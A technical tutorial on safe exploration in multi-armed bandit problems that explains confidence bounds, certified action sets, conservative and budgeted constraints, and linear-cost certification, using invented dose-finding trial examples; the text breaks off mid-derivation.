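# Safe exploration in bandit problems with structured action sets

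## Bandit problems, unsafe actions and structured action sets

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, an algorithm picks one action from a set and observes a noisy reward for that action alone. It does not know at the start which action is best, and it aims to maximise its total reward. The name refers to a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out at different rates. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), Thompson introduced the problem in the context of clinical trials and Robbins gave it its modern form. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, lists later uses that include placing adverts, setting prices, routing internet traffic and controlling robots.

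Safe exploration in a bandit problem means learning by trying actions when some are unacceptable and nobody knows beforehand which ones. A drug may be toxic at a dose that no patient has yet received. A change in electricity prices may push demand past what a power line can carry. An algorithm that has to avoid such actions cannot find them by trying them, so it must judge an action from the results of other actions. Whether it can do so depends on the action set, which contains all the actions available in a round. An action set is structured when its members share features or parts. For example, two doses of the same drug share features, and two lists of adverts may include some of the same adverts.

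### Rounds, rewards and regret

A clinical trial that compares three drugs can be modelled as a bandit problem in which each round is one patient. The algorithm assigns the patient a drug and records whether the patient improved, which is the reward, and whether the patient suffered a serious side effect, which is the cost. Both results are noisy because patients respond differently to the same drug. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) uses a model of this kind, in which every arm (the usual word for an action in a bandit problem) has an unknown average reward and an unknown average risk, and the algorithm receives a limit on the risk in advance. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the true averages are as follows.

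| Drug | Chance of improvement (reward) | Chance of a serious side effect (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 |

These numbers are invented, but the limit is realistic. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) gives 0.2 to 0.35 as the typical target for the probability of toxicity in early trials of cancer drugs. An action is safe here if its expected cost stays within the limit, which is the usual definition in the theory but not the only one. Drugs A and B are therefore safe, C is unsafe, and B is the best safe action.

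Regret is the total expected reward that the algorithm loses, over all rounds, compared with playing the best safe action every time. Giving drug A to 100 patients adds 100 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 20 to the regret, because 20 fewer patients are expected to improve than if they had all received B. Drug C is unsafe but has a higher reward than B, so each patient who receives it subtracts 0.1 from the regret. An algorithm can therefore have low regret while choosing unsafe actions, so the limit on cost must be a separate requirement.

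To keep regret low, an algorithm must both explore (try arms it knows little about) and exploit (play the arm that looks best so far). The simplest plan is to try every arm a fixed number of times and then commit to the one with the best average. Slivkins shows that with a well-chosen number of trials, the regret of this plan grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. Algorithms that adjust their exploration based on earlier results reduce this to roughly √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret would be 10,000 for the simple plan and 1,000 for the adaptive algorithms.

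### Confidence bounds and the upper-confidence-bound rule

Adaptive exploring needs a measure of how much the algorithm still does not know about an arm. After n trials of an arm, the average of the n results estimates the arm's true average, and a confidence bound limits how far off that estimate may be. For results between 0 and 1, Slivkins uses the margin

√(2 log T / n).

The upper and lower confidence bounds are the observed average plus and minus the margin. Slivkins proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T², every arm's true average lies between its bounds in every round. In a trial with 1,000 patients, the margin is about 0.37 after 100 patients on a drug and about 0.19 after 400, because halving it requires four times as much data.

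The upper-confidence-bound rule, which goes back to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985, is to play the arm with the highest upper bound on reward. An arm can have a high upper bound because its average is good or because the algorithm has hardly tried it, and both are reasons to play it. To see why this works, suppose all the bounds are correct. The chosen arm's upper bound is at least as high as the best arm's upper bound, which is at least the best arm's true average. The chosen arm's upper bound also exceeds its own true average by at most twice the margin. The chosen arm therefore falls short of the best by at most 2√(2 log T / n), so an arm that the algorithm has played many times cannot be much worse than the best one. Added up over K arms, this gives a regret of order √(KT log T).

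Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the margin as √(2 log(T²/δ) / n) for results with standard normal noise. The user chooses δ, and each upper bound fails with probability below δ/T². In safe exploration, the failure probability δ is the chance that the algorithm plays an unsafe action at any point in the run. Making δ much smaller widens the margin only slightly. With T = 1,000 rounds, for example, cutting δ from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent widens it by about 7 per cent.

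For an arm that the algorithm has never tried, n is zero and the upper bound is infinite. Chen, Chi and colleagues point out that the rule therefore plays every arm exactly once in the first K rounds. In the example, one of the first three patients receives drug C whatever the value of δ. Because the rule ignores cost and C has the highest reward, it settles on this unsafe drug as evidence accumulates.

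### Certified and possibly safe actions

The obvious fix is to compute confidence bounds for cost as well. Let L_t(x) and U_t(x) be the lower and upper confidence bounds on the cost of action x in round t, and let b be the limit. These bounds and the limit define two sets of actions.

- The certified set holds the actions that satisfy **U_t(x) ≤ b**. Even the highest cost consistent with the data is within the limit.
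- The possibly safe set holds the actions that satisfy **L_t(x) ≤ b**. The lowest cost consistent with the data is within the limit, so the data have not yet ruled the action out.

As long as the bounds are correct, every certified action is safe and every safe action is possibly safe. The algorithm never sees the true safe set. The names for these sets vary between papers. *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Hou, Tan and Zhong, 2023) uses the terms "empirically safe" and "possibly safe" for solutions. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) calls its certified set the safe decision set and describes it as a conservative inner approximation of the true one.

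An algorithm that plays only certified actions stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ. However, the best safe action may lie outside the certified set for a long time, which Amani and colleagues name as a key difference from the ordinary analysis of regret. An algorithm that can play any possibly safe action always has the best safe action available, but it will also play unsafe actions until the data exclude them.

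Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama's algorithm plays each arm once and then, in every round, picks the arm with the highest upper bound on reward from the possibly safe set, meaning the arms not yet ruled out. In the three-drug trial, the algorithm rules out C only when the lower bound on its rate of serious side effects rises above 0.3. If C's observed rate equals its true rate of 0.6, the margin has to fall below 0.3, which takes 154 patients with 1,000 rounds and the margin given by Slivkins. About 92 of them would suffer the serious side effect. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama use tighter bounds, which reduce the number, but their guarantee still allows unsafe plays to grow with the logarithm of T.

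Choosing from the certified set fails in a different way, because the set starts empty. Drug B, with a true cost of 0.1, enters the set once the margin has fallen to 0.2, which requires giving B to 346 patients. The algorithm can't give B to any of them, because B is not yet certified.

### Why unrelated arms cannot be explored safely

Sharper statistics would lower the figure of 346, but neither they nor a better rule could bring it to zero. Suppose two trials are identical except that drug C is safe and better than every other drug by at least Δ in one, and breaches the limit in the other. Until the first patient receives C, the algorithm's results follow the same probabilities in both trials, so its chance of ever giving C is the same in both. To be safe in the trial where C is dangerous, it must keep that chance at or below δ. In the trial where C is the best drug, it therefore has a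 probability of at least 1 − δ of never giving C, in which case it loses at least Δ in every round. Its expected regret is at least (1 − δ)ΔT, so its average regret per round stays at or above (1 − δ)Δ however long the trial lasts.

The argument applies to any algorithm, provided that results for A and B carry no information about C. *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving* (Katariya, Kveton and colleagues, 2018) also concludes that an algorithm cannot, in general, learn the best action without ever taking a bad one, because it has to try unknown actions and some of those are bad.

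One response is to allow some unsafe plays. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) limits their number to a constant by accepting a mild loss of optimality. Allowing some unsafe plays is reasonable when choosing adverts but harder to defend when choosing treatments for patients. The other response is to learn or assume how the arms are related.

### How structure connects one action to another

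A dose-finding trial of a single drug usually has between three and ten dose levels, and trial designers commonly assume that toxicity rises with the dose. Aziz and colleagues explain that such trials cannot simply randomise patients across all the levels, because patients on high doses would face very high toxicity and those on low doses would get no benefit. Under the assumption that toxicity rises with the dose, if the fourth level is safe, so are the three below it, but the fifth may not be. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama note that an ordering of doses does not extend to different drugs tested side by side in one trial.

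To certify a larger action as safe, the algorithm needs a limit on how fast the cost can rise. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) gets this limit from a strong assumption. It models the dose as a number between 0 and 1, and the expected toxicity as a known increasing function of the dose multiplied by an unknown sensitivity that depends on the patient's characteristics. Suppose that the known function equals 0.1 at a low dose and 1 at the full dose. If similar patients on the low dose show an average toxicity of 0.02, their sensitivity is about 0.2, before any allowance for error. Their expected toxicity at the full dose is then also about 0.2, which the algorithm can estimate without giving that dose. The algorithm can start from the zero dose, which is always safe. But if earlier studies got the dose-response curve wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, and confidence bounds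 that assume the curve is correct will not account for the error.

Slivkins distinguishes assumptions by how far they let an algorithm generalize from one action to others. If reward or cost is a linear function of an action's features, the algorithm can use results from one action to learn about very distant ones. If it knows only that nearby actions have similar values, it can learn about an action only from others close to it. In *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021) study the search for the best safe drug under a linear assumption and then under the weaker assumption that reward and cost are monotonic.

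Most of the theory starts from the linear case, in the following notation.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | an action, written as a list (vector) of d numbers; x_t is the action in round t |
| d | the dimension: how many numbers describe an action |
| θ·x | the expected reward of x, that is θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d, with θ unknown |
| a·x | the expected cost of x, with a unknown |
| b | the limit: x is safe if a·x ≤ b |
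| T | the horizon, or number of rounds |
| δ | the failure probability |

If x* is the best safe action, the regret is the sum of θ·x* − θ·x_t over the T rounds. In *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*, Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026) use essentially this formulation with several safety constraints, and note that the learner is usually also given one action known to be safe, here called a seed action. They prove that, even when no safety constraint binds, no algorithm that learns from ordinary samples can keep its worst-case regret below the order of (d − 1)√T. Safety therefore adds little to the long-run regret of a safe algorithm whose regret grows as √T.

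Unrelated arms fit the same notation if each arm's feature vector has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. The dimension d then equals the number of arms, each play gives information about only one entry of a, and the linear assumption restricts nothing. Linearity helps when actions share features, most clearly when a few numbers describe many actions.

### Kinds of action set

Even with a linear cost, the difficulty of the problem depends on which vectors x the algorithm may choose. The easiest case is a continuous region. Amani and colleagues, for example, allow every point of a convex set, meaning a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. One of their motivating examples is managing electricity demand, where the limits of the power grid become linear constraints on demand. In a region like this, the algorithm can move away from a safe action in arbitrarily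 small steps. Cost changes gradually, so if the starting action is strictly within the limit, a short enough step from it is also safe.

Star-convexity is a weaker condition than convexity. A star-convex set must contain the straight line from one fixed centre, here the seed action, to each of its points. Suppose that a patient may take any dose of one drug or any dose of another, but never both. On a graph with one drug on each axis, the permitted doses form an L. The set is not convex, since a half-and-half mixture is forbidden, but the line from any permitted dose back to zero stays inside it. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which the set is not even star-convex. A car approaching an intersection can go slowly and let the traffic pass, or accelerate hard and merge ahead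 of it. Everything in between risks a collision, so no line of permitted actions joins the two.

Often the options form a finite list of feature vectors. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (2026) mentions a design by Lee and colleagues that searches a grid of permitted drug combinations. If each combination is described by the amounts of two drugs and cost is linear in those amounts, then d is 2 however long the list is, and results from a few combinations yield estimates for all of them. However, the algorithm can't explore in small steps, because the next combination on the grid is some distance away and can be tried only if the data certify it as safe. This is an obstacle because, as Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama observe, the earlier linear methods that enforce the limit in every round need a continuous action set to explore.

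In the last kind of action set, each action is a combination of items. Hou and colleagues describe a social media influencer who can post only a few of the available adverts each day, some of which may expose viewers to fraud. With d adverts, x is a list of d zeros and ones that marks the adverts posted. Both the expected reward and the risk, which their model measures as a variance, are sums over the posted adverts. The algorithm receives semi-bandit feedback, meaning that it observes the result of each posted advert and not just the total. There are more than two million ways to pick 5 adverts out of 50, but estimates for the 50 individual adverts are enough to bound the risk of every combination, including those never posted.

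The algorithm also can't change a list of adverts by arbitrarily small amounts. Two lists that share four of their five adverts can differ in risk by as much as one advert contributes, so the safety of one list is no evidence that the other is safe until the algorithm has data on the advert that changed. To get that data safely, it has to post the new advert in another combination whose total risk is certain to stay within the limit.

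## Choosing what the safety requirement demands

An expected cost within the limit is only one way to define a safe action. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that a requirement can concern something separate from the reward, such as toxicity, or the reward itself, for example by keeping it above a baseline. A baseline is an existing, trusted action or policy. The requirement can apply to each round or to the running total, and to expected results or to the noisy results that actually occur. These choices affect whether safe exploration is possible. For example, an algorithm can safely explore unrelated arms if only the running total has to meet the requirement, but not if every round does.

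### Expected cost in every round

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, require that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

a·x_t ≤ b in every round t.

Examples include a drug with side effects and app notifications that increase engagement but lead some users to opt out. The company wants to keep the opt-out rate below a threshold. No single user's decision matters much, so a limit on the expected cost is enough.

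If a run contains an unsafe action, the guarantee does not limit how many more follow. The cost limit stays the same throughout the run, so even after 1,000 rounds of low-cost actions, an algorithm may not play one that exceeds it. Pacchiano and colleagues also study a looser version that limits only the average cost over the algorithm's random choice of action, because the stricter one often makes algorithms overly cautious.

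### Realised cost when noise grows with the action

A dose whose expected toxicity is within the limit can still harm a patient who reacts badly. In August 2026, Dragazis and Pacchiano proposed limiting the realised cost, noise included. In their model of dosing, the cost in round t is

C_t = g(x_t) · (c_t + ξ_t),

where g is the known dose-response curve, c_t is the patient's sensitivity (the expected toxicity at the full dose) and ξ_t is noise. A higher dose therefore raises both the average toxicity and the spread around it. Robots can behave in a similar way, since a faster movement may end in a less predictable position.

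The requirement is that C_t stays within b with probability at least 1 − ε in each round. A dose x meets it if

g(x) · (c_t + κ√(2 log(1/ε))) ≤ b,

where κ is a known bound on the spread of the noise (for normally distributed noise, its standard deviation). The noise exceeds κ√(2 log(1/ε)) with probability at most ε. The algorithm does not know c_t, so it uses an upper confidence bound instead. The certified set is then an interval from zero to the largest dose that passes.

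Suppose the limit is 0.4, a patient's expected toxicity at the full dose is 0.3, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. A constraint on expected cost permits the full dose, although about 31 per cent of such patients would exceed the limit. With ε = 0.05, the condition limits g(x) to about 0.51. At that dose, fewer than 1 per cent of patients exceed the limit. This is well below the permitted 5 per cent because the condition must also cover other noise distributions.

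Unlike δ, ε applies to each round separately. Over 1,000 patients, ε = 0.05 allows an average of 50 realised costs above the limit. To keep the chance of any realised cost exceeding the limit to 5 per cent over all 1,000 patients, the user can set ε to 0.05/1,000. In the example, this lowers the largest allowed g(x) from 0.51 to 0.34, before any allowance for error in estimating c_t.

Dragazis and Pacchiano ran simulations of 10,000 rounds with ten cost limits between 0.1 and 1.0. With their method, realised costs exceeded the limit 0.02 per cent of the time at every setting. With a method that controls only the expected cost, realised costs exceeded it 24 per cent of the time at the lowest limit and 13 per cent at the highest. The second method is not designed to control realised costs, so the gap reflects the difference between the two requirements more than the quality of the algorithms.

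Dragazis and Pacchiano also used NASA measurements of ageing lithium-ion batteries, with current as the dose, voltage change as the reward and temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated it as the true model, so this test does not show what happens when the linear assumption is wrong.

They prove that regret grows as d√T, up to logarithmic factors, but they measure it against the best dose that meets the same realised-cost condition. In their model g also multiplies the reward, so in the example the stricter requirement roughly halves the patient's expected benefit, and their regret measure doesn't include that loss.

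A limit on realised cost adds less when the cost is a yes-or-no event. In the three-drug trial, each patient either suffers a serious side effect (cost 1) or does not (cost 0). Keeping the realised cost below 0.3 with 95 per cent probability therefore just means keeping the rate of side effects at or below 5 per cent. Drug A meets this limit, but drug B, with a rate of 10 per cent, does not.

### Reward in every round compared with a baseline

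Sometimes nobody has set a limit on cost, but an existing treatment or policy works acceptably. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, require that

θ·x_t ≥ (1 − α) r_b in every round t,

where r_b is the expected reward of the baseline action in that round and α is the fraction of it that the user is willing to lose. If the standard treatment helps half of all patients and α is 0.1, every patient must receive a treatment with at least a 45 per cent chance of helping. The aim is that the experiment harms no single patient. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same requirement.

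This requirement makes the best safe action easier to certify than a limit on cost does. The best action is at least as good as the baseline, so it clears the threshold by at least αr_b, and the algorithm can certify it once the estimates are precise enough. Under a limit on cost, the best safe action may lie exactly on the limit, where any uncertainty keeps it out of the certified set. Moradipari and colleagues show that their algorithm falls back on the baseline in only about log T rounds. In those rounds it mixes the baseline action with a small random one, so it keeps learning. Such mixtures exist in a convex action set but not in a list of separate arms.

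### Saving credit and spending it on a bad action

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its current revenue at any point. If r_s is the expected reward of the action in round s and r₀ is that of the current website, the requirement is

r_1 + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α) r₀ t for every t up to T,

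with α = 0.1. The difference between the two sides is the algorithm's credit. Each round with the current website adds αr₀ to it, and the algorithm can later spend this credit on an action that earns less than the threshold.

Suppose r₀ is 0.5. Each round with the current website adds 0.05, and each round with a version that earns nothing uses up 0.45. After nine rounds with the current website, the algorithm can try the worthless version once. After 900, it can try it 100 times in a row. A per-round requirement with the same α never allows the worthless version, whatever the earlier rounds earned, because every action must have an expected reward of at least 0.45.

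Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the arm with the highest upper bound on reward. It then calculates what its credit would be after playing that arm, using a lower bound for each unknown reward. It plays the arm if the result is not negative, and the default otherwise. Rewards cannot be negative, so an untried arm counts as zero. The algorithm can therefore try such an arm once it has enough credit to cover a reward of zero, without any evidence from similar arms. The argument that no algorithm can safely explore unrelated arms does not apply, because playing a bad arm for the first time no longer breaks the requirement.

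While the algorithm saves by playing the default, it learns nothing about the alternatives. This adds regret of order K/(αr₀) for K arms, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving α doubles the extra regret. Wu and colleagues prove that extra regret of this order is unavoidable in the worst case, even for an algorithm that has to meet the requirement only in the last round. In practice, an algorithm with only a final target can explore early, and in their simulations one such algorithm performed very well but broke the requirement in the early rounds.

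*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) applies the same requirement to rewards that are linear in an action's features. Its algorithm plays the most promising action only if the running total would meet the requirement for every value of θ consistent with the data. Once the algorithm plays good actions, its margin above the requirement grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the uncertainty in the total grows only about as fast as the square root of that number. The check therefore fails in a limited number of rounds, and the extra regret does not grow with T. In simulations with 100 arms described by four features, the algorithm met the requirement throughout the first 1,000 rounds. The standard linear algorithm violated it in many of those rounds, especially when α was small.

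How often the algorithm has to fall back on the baseline also depends on how it calculates whether a new action is safe. Bounding the rewards of the new action and the baseline separately counts their shared uncertainty twice. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) bounds the difference directly, which cut the share of rounds spent on the baseline from 88 to 19 per cent in one simulated setting. Recalculating the credit from earlier rounds as new data arrived cut it to 0.5 per cent. When all the historical data came from the baseline, however, bounding the difference alone still left the share at 92 per cent, because observing one action repeatedly reveals little about actions with other features.

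Falling back on the baseline can be even less informative when users only compare two items. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, point out that showing the baseline next to itself yields no information. Their requirement counts only the better item in each pair, so their algorithm can safely show the baseline next to the item expected to be most informative.

All these guarantees concern expected rewards, but a company with debts to pay may care about the money it actually receives. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) therefore applies the requirement to realised rewards and meets it with certainty. Before trying an arm, its algorithm checks that the total reward would be high enough even if the next reward were zero. This works because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the default arm pays a known, constant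 amount. The comparison is harder when the baseline's results vary. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that allowing for the noise would add slack of order √t, which makes the requirement looser over time.

### A budget for the whole run

A shop with 500 items in stock can test prices until it has sold them all. Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013), in *Bandits with Knapsacks*, describe such problems with the requirement

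C_1 + … + C_T ≤ B,

where C_t is the amount of a resource used in round t and B is the budget. There may be several resources, and the run stops when one of them exceeds its budget. The model also suits an advertiser's spending or the materials for a medical trial. No action is unsafe in itself, since an expensive one only brings the end of the run closer. The algorithm also has the whole budget at the start, whereas a conservative bandit has to earn its credit first.

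Because the budget covers the whole run, the best policy may alternate between actions. Badanidiyuru and colleagues give an example with d resources and d actions, where every action earns the same reward but uses up a different resource. Repeating one action exhausts its resource and leaves the others unused, so alternating among all d actions earns d times as much.

A run can stay within a total budget and still use too much of it early. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) rules this out by requiring total resource use to stay within ct after every round t, where c is the amount that becomes available per round. A factory that produces goods at a constant rate faces this requirement, because it cannot sell stock it does not have. The algorithm skips a round if any action might break the limit. It also uses slightly less than it could, which builds up a reserve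 for actions that use more and so reduces skipped rounds.

### One trial under six requirements

The following invented trial has ten patients and scores both toxicity (cost) and benefit (reward) from 0 to 1. The cost limit is 0.3. The standard treatment has an expected reward of 0.5 and α is 0.2, so the reward threshold is 0.4 per patient. Credit is the total expected reward so far minus 0.4 for each patient treated.

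| Patient | Treatment | Expected cost | Realised cost | Expected reward | Realised reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Standard | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Standard | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 4 | Standard | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 5 | Drug P | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 6 | Drug Q | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
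| 7 | Drug Q | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.7 |
| 8 | Drug Q | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 9 | Drug Q | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 1.3 |
| 10 | Drug Q | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 1.6 |

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.3 for every patient | Met (the highest is 0.25) |
| Realised cost at most 0.3 for every patient | Broken at patient 7 (0.41) |
| Expected reward at least 0.4 for every patient | Broken at patient 5 (0.1) |
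| Total expected reward at least 0.4 per patient so far | Met (credit never falls below 0.1) |
| Total realised reward at least 0.4 per patient so far | Broken at patient 5 (1.87 against 2.0) |
| Total realised cost at most 2 | Broken at patient 10 (2.12) |

The fifth patient received drug P, which was nearly useless, but the trial still met the requirement on total expected reward because the first four patients had built up a surplus. If drug P had been given first, the trial would have failed that requirement immediately, with a total of 0.1 against a threshold of 0.4. A larger cost budget of 2.5 would have allowed the whole trial, including the seventh patient's toxicity of 0.41.

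### Which requirement suits which problem

The choice depends mainly on whether a good result in one round makes up for a bad one in another. A company's losses in one round can largely be offset by revenue from others, since the money goes into the same account, and a cumulative requirement lets the company explore versions of its website that have nothing in common. In a clinical trial, good results do not offset bad ones, because benefiting the first four patients does not help the fifth. Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, observe that a cumulative requirement does not penalise a strategy that alternates between missing a target and exceeding it. They therefore add up only the shortfalls, so that good rounds cannot cancel bad ones.

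A requirement based on a baseline is useful when current practice is acceptable and well measured, but if it only sets a threshold on reward, it does not restrict side effects. A more effective drug could meet the threshold and still be more toxic than the standard treatment. Where side effects matter, the trial also needs a limit on them. A budget suits problems where the concern is running out of something, but it is a poor choice when a single event can cause serious harm.

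Limiting realised cost protects most directly against a single bad outcome, such as an overheated battery. It requires a reliable bound on the noise and at least one useful action with little enough noise to meet the limit. If the noise is equally large for every action, the algorithm cannot reduce it by choosing a different action. Limiting the expected cost in every round protects less, but the algorithm can average out the noise over repeated trials. This requirement suits costs that are probabilities, such as the rate of serious side effects.

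## Judging untried actions when cost is linear

An algorithm that must keep the expected cost within a limit in every round needs an upper bound on the cost of actions it has never played. If cost is linear, the expected cost of action x is a·x, where a is an unknown vector with d entries, so every observed cost gives noisy information about the same d numbers. Once the algorithm knows a to within some error, it can bound the cost of every action in the set.

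The examples below use an invented trial of two drugs. An action x lists the two doses as fractions of the full dose, and the algorithm may choose any x whose length ‖x‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared doses) is at most 1. Giving no drug has no cost and serves as the seed action. The limit b is 0.5.

### Estimating the cost vector

Before round t, the algorithm has the actions x_s and the observed costs C_s from all earlier rounds s. Regularised least squares estimates a by the vector v that minimises

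Σ (C_s − v·x_s)² + λ‖v‖².

The sum measures how badly v fits the data. The second term, with a constant λ > 0 that the user chooses, pulls the estimate towards zero and guarantees a unique answer even if the algorithm has not yet tried every direction. The solution is

â = V⁻¹ Σ C_s x_s, where V = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ.

The matrix V records how much the algorithm has explored each direction. In the two-drug trial, its first diagonal entry is λ plus the sum of the squared doses of drug 1, and its second is the same for drug 2. The other entries are zero if no patient has received both drugs. With λ = 1, for example, 396 patients on half a dose of drug 1 and 12 patients on half a dose of drug 2 give V = diag(100, 4). The algorithm estimates the reward vector θ in the same way, using the observed rewards and the same V.

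### The confidence ellipsoid

The next step is to limit how far a can be from â. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true vector satisfies

(a − â)ᵀ V (a − â) ≤ β² in every round.

The vectors that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid centred on â, which is narrow in directions that the algorithm has explored often and wide in the others. For actions of length at most 1, its width in round t is

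β = ρ√(d log((1 + (t − 1)/λ)/δ)) + √λ S_a,

where ρ is a known bound on the spread of the noise and S_a is a known upper limit on the length of a. The first term covers the noise and grows very slowly with t. The second corrects for the pull towards zero. In the trial with 408 patients, δ = 0.05, S_a = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.24 give β ≈ 2.

Suppose the estimate is â = (0.6, 0.2). With β = 2, the ellipsoid extends 2/√100 = 0.2 on either side of the estimate for drug 1 and 2/√4 = 1 on either side for drug 2. The true cost of a full dose therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.8 for drug 1, and between −0.8 and 1.2 for drug 2.

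The standard theory of least squares does not directly give such a guarantee, because a bandit algorithm chooses each action using earlier noisy results, so the actions and the noise are not independent. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that several earlier papers made mistakes by overlooking this. Their bound also covers all rounds at once, which suits safe exploration because δ applies to the whole run. It requires noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) derives similar confidence sets for other kinds of noise.

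### The certified set

To certify an action, the algorithm has to consider the worst cost vector in the ellipsoid. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no vector in the ellipsoid gives x a cost more than

w(x) = β√(xᵀV⁻¹x)

above or below the estimate â·x. The square root is the length of x weighted by V⁻¹, so w(x) is small if the algorithm has explored the direction of x well. The certified set therefore contains the actions with

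â·x + w(x) ≤ b,

and the possibly safe set contains those with â·x − w(x) ≤ b. For unrelated arms, w(x) reduces to β/√(λ + n) after n plays of the arm, which shrinks with the number of plays in the same way as the margin for an ordinary bandit.

Doubling an action doubles both â·x and w(x), so an upper bound for one action determines the upper bounds for all its multiples. The algorithm can therefore certify actions in a given direction up to length b divided by the upper bound at length 1.

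| Direction | Estimated cost at length 1 | Margin w | Upper bound | Certified length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 only | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.625 |
| Drug 2 only | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 0.417 |
| Equal doses of both | 0.566 | 0.721 | 1.287 | 0.389 |

Drug 1 appears to be three times as toxic as drug 2, but the algorithm can certify a larger dose of it because far more patients have received it. More data would reverse the order. If the estimates and β stayed the same, the algorithm could certify a full dose of drug 2 after about 162 more half doses, but it could never certify more than 0.833 of a dose of drug 1, because 0.6 × 0.833 reaches the limit.

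The algorithm can also certify a mixture of the two drugs that no patient has received. To do this, it relies on the linear model's assumption that the drugs' toxicities add up. If the drugs interact, the true cost can exceed the upper bound, and data from the 408 patients who received one drug each can't reveal the interaction.

If a is known to have length at most S_a, an algorithm can also certify some actions as safe without any data. The cost of x is at most S_a‖x‖, so every action of length up to b/S_a is safe, which here means 0.5 in any direction. For drug 2 this is further than the data alone can certify, because the ellipsoid allows a cost of 1.2 for the full dose, while the length bound limits it to 1. This method does not work for a set of unrelated arms, because an algorithm cannot play a small fraction of an arm.

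### Why plain optimism fails

One way to combine safety with the upper-confidence-bound rule is to play the certified action with the highest upper bound on reward, but the usual proof that the rule has low regret may then fail. The proof relies on the chosen action's upper bound being at least as high as the best action's. This is guaranteed only if the best action is among the options, and under a safety constraint it may not yet be certified.

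Suppose that each patient receives only one drug, and that drug 1 is so well studied that a full dose is known to be safe and to have a reward of 0.8. A full dose of drug 2 has a true cost of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.9, so it is the best safe action. The algorithm's estimates for drug 2 happen to be exact, but the margin for a full dose is still 0.5 for both cost and reward. The upper bound on the cost of a full dose is therefore 1.0, so the algorithm may give at most half a dose. The upper bound on the reward of half a dose is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. This is less than the 0.8 from a full dose of drug 1, so the algorithm chooses drug 1. It then gets no new data on drug 2, so it repeats this choice for every later patient and loses 0.1 in reward each time.

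In an ordinary bandit problem, uncertainty about drug 2 would make the algorithm more likely to try it. Here the same uncertainty also limits the dose, which can cancel that effect. Amani and colleagues avoid the problem by starting their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, with a phase of random safe actions. The methods below don't need this phase because they change how the algorithm chooses actions from the first round.

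### Enlarging the reward bonus

One remedy is to keep choosing from the certified set but multiply the margin on reward by a constant κ > 1. The algorithm then plays the certified action with the highest value of

θ̂·x + κw(x).

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) introduced the underlying idea of using confidence intervals of different widths for reward and cost. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) shows that κ = 1 + 2S/b is large enough for a linear cost, where S is a known upper limit on the length of θ.

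Their proof looks at a scaled-down version of the best safe action x*. Since the true cost of x* is at most b, the upper bound on its cost is at most b + 2w(x*). Multiplying x* by

α = b / (b + 2w(x*))

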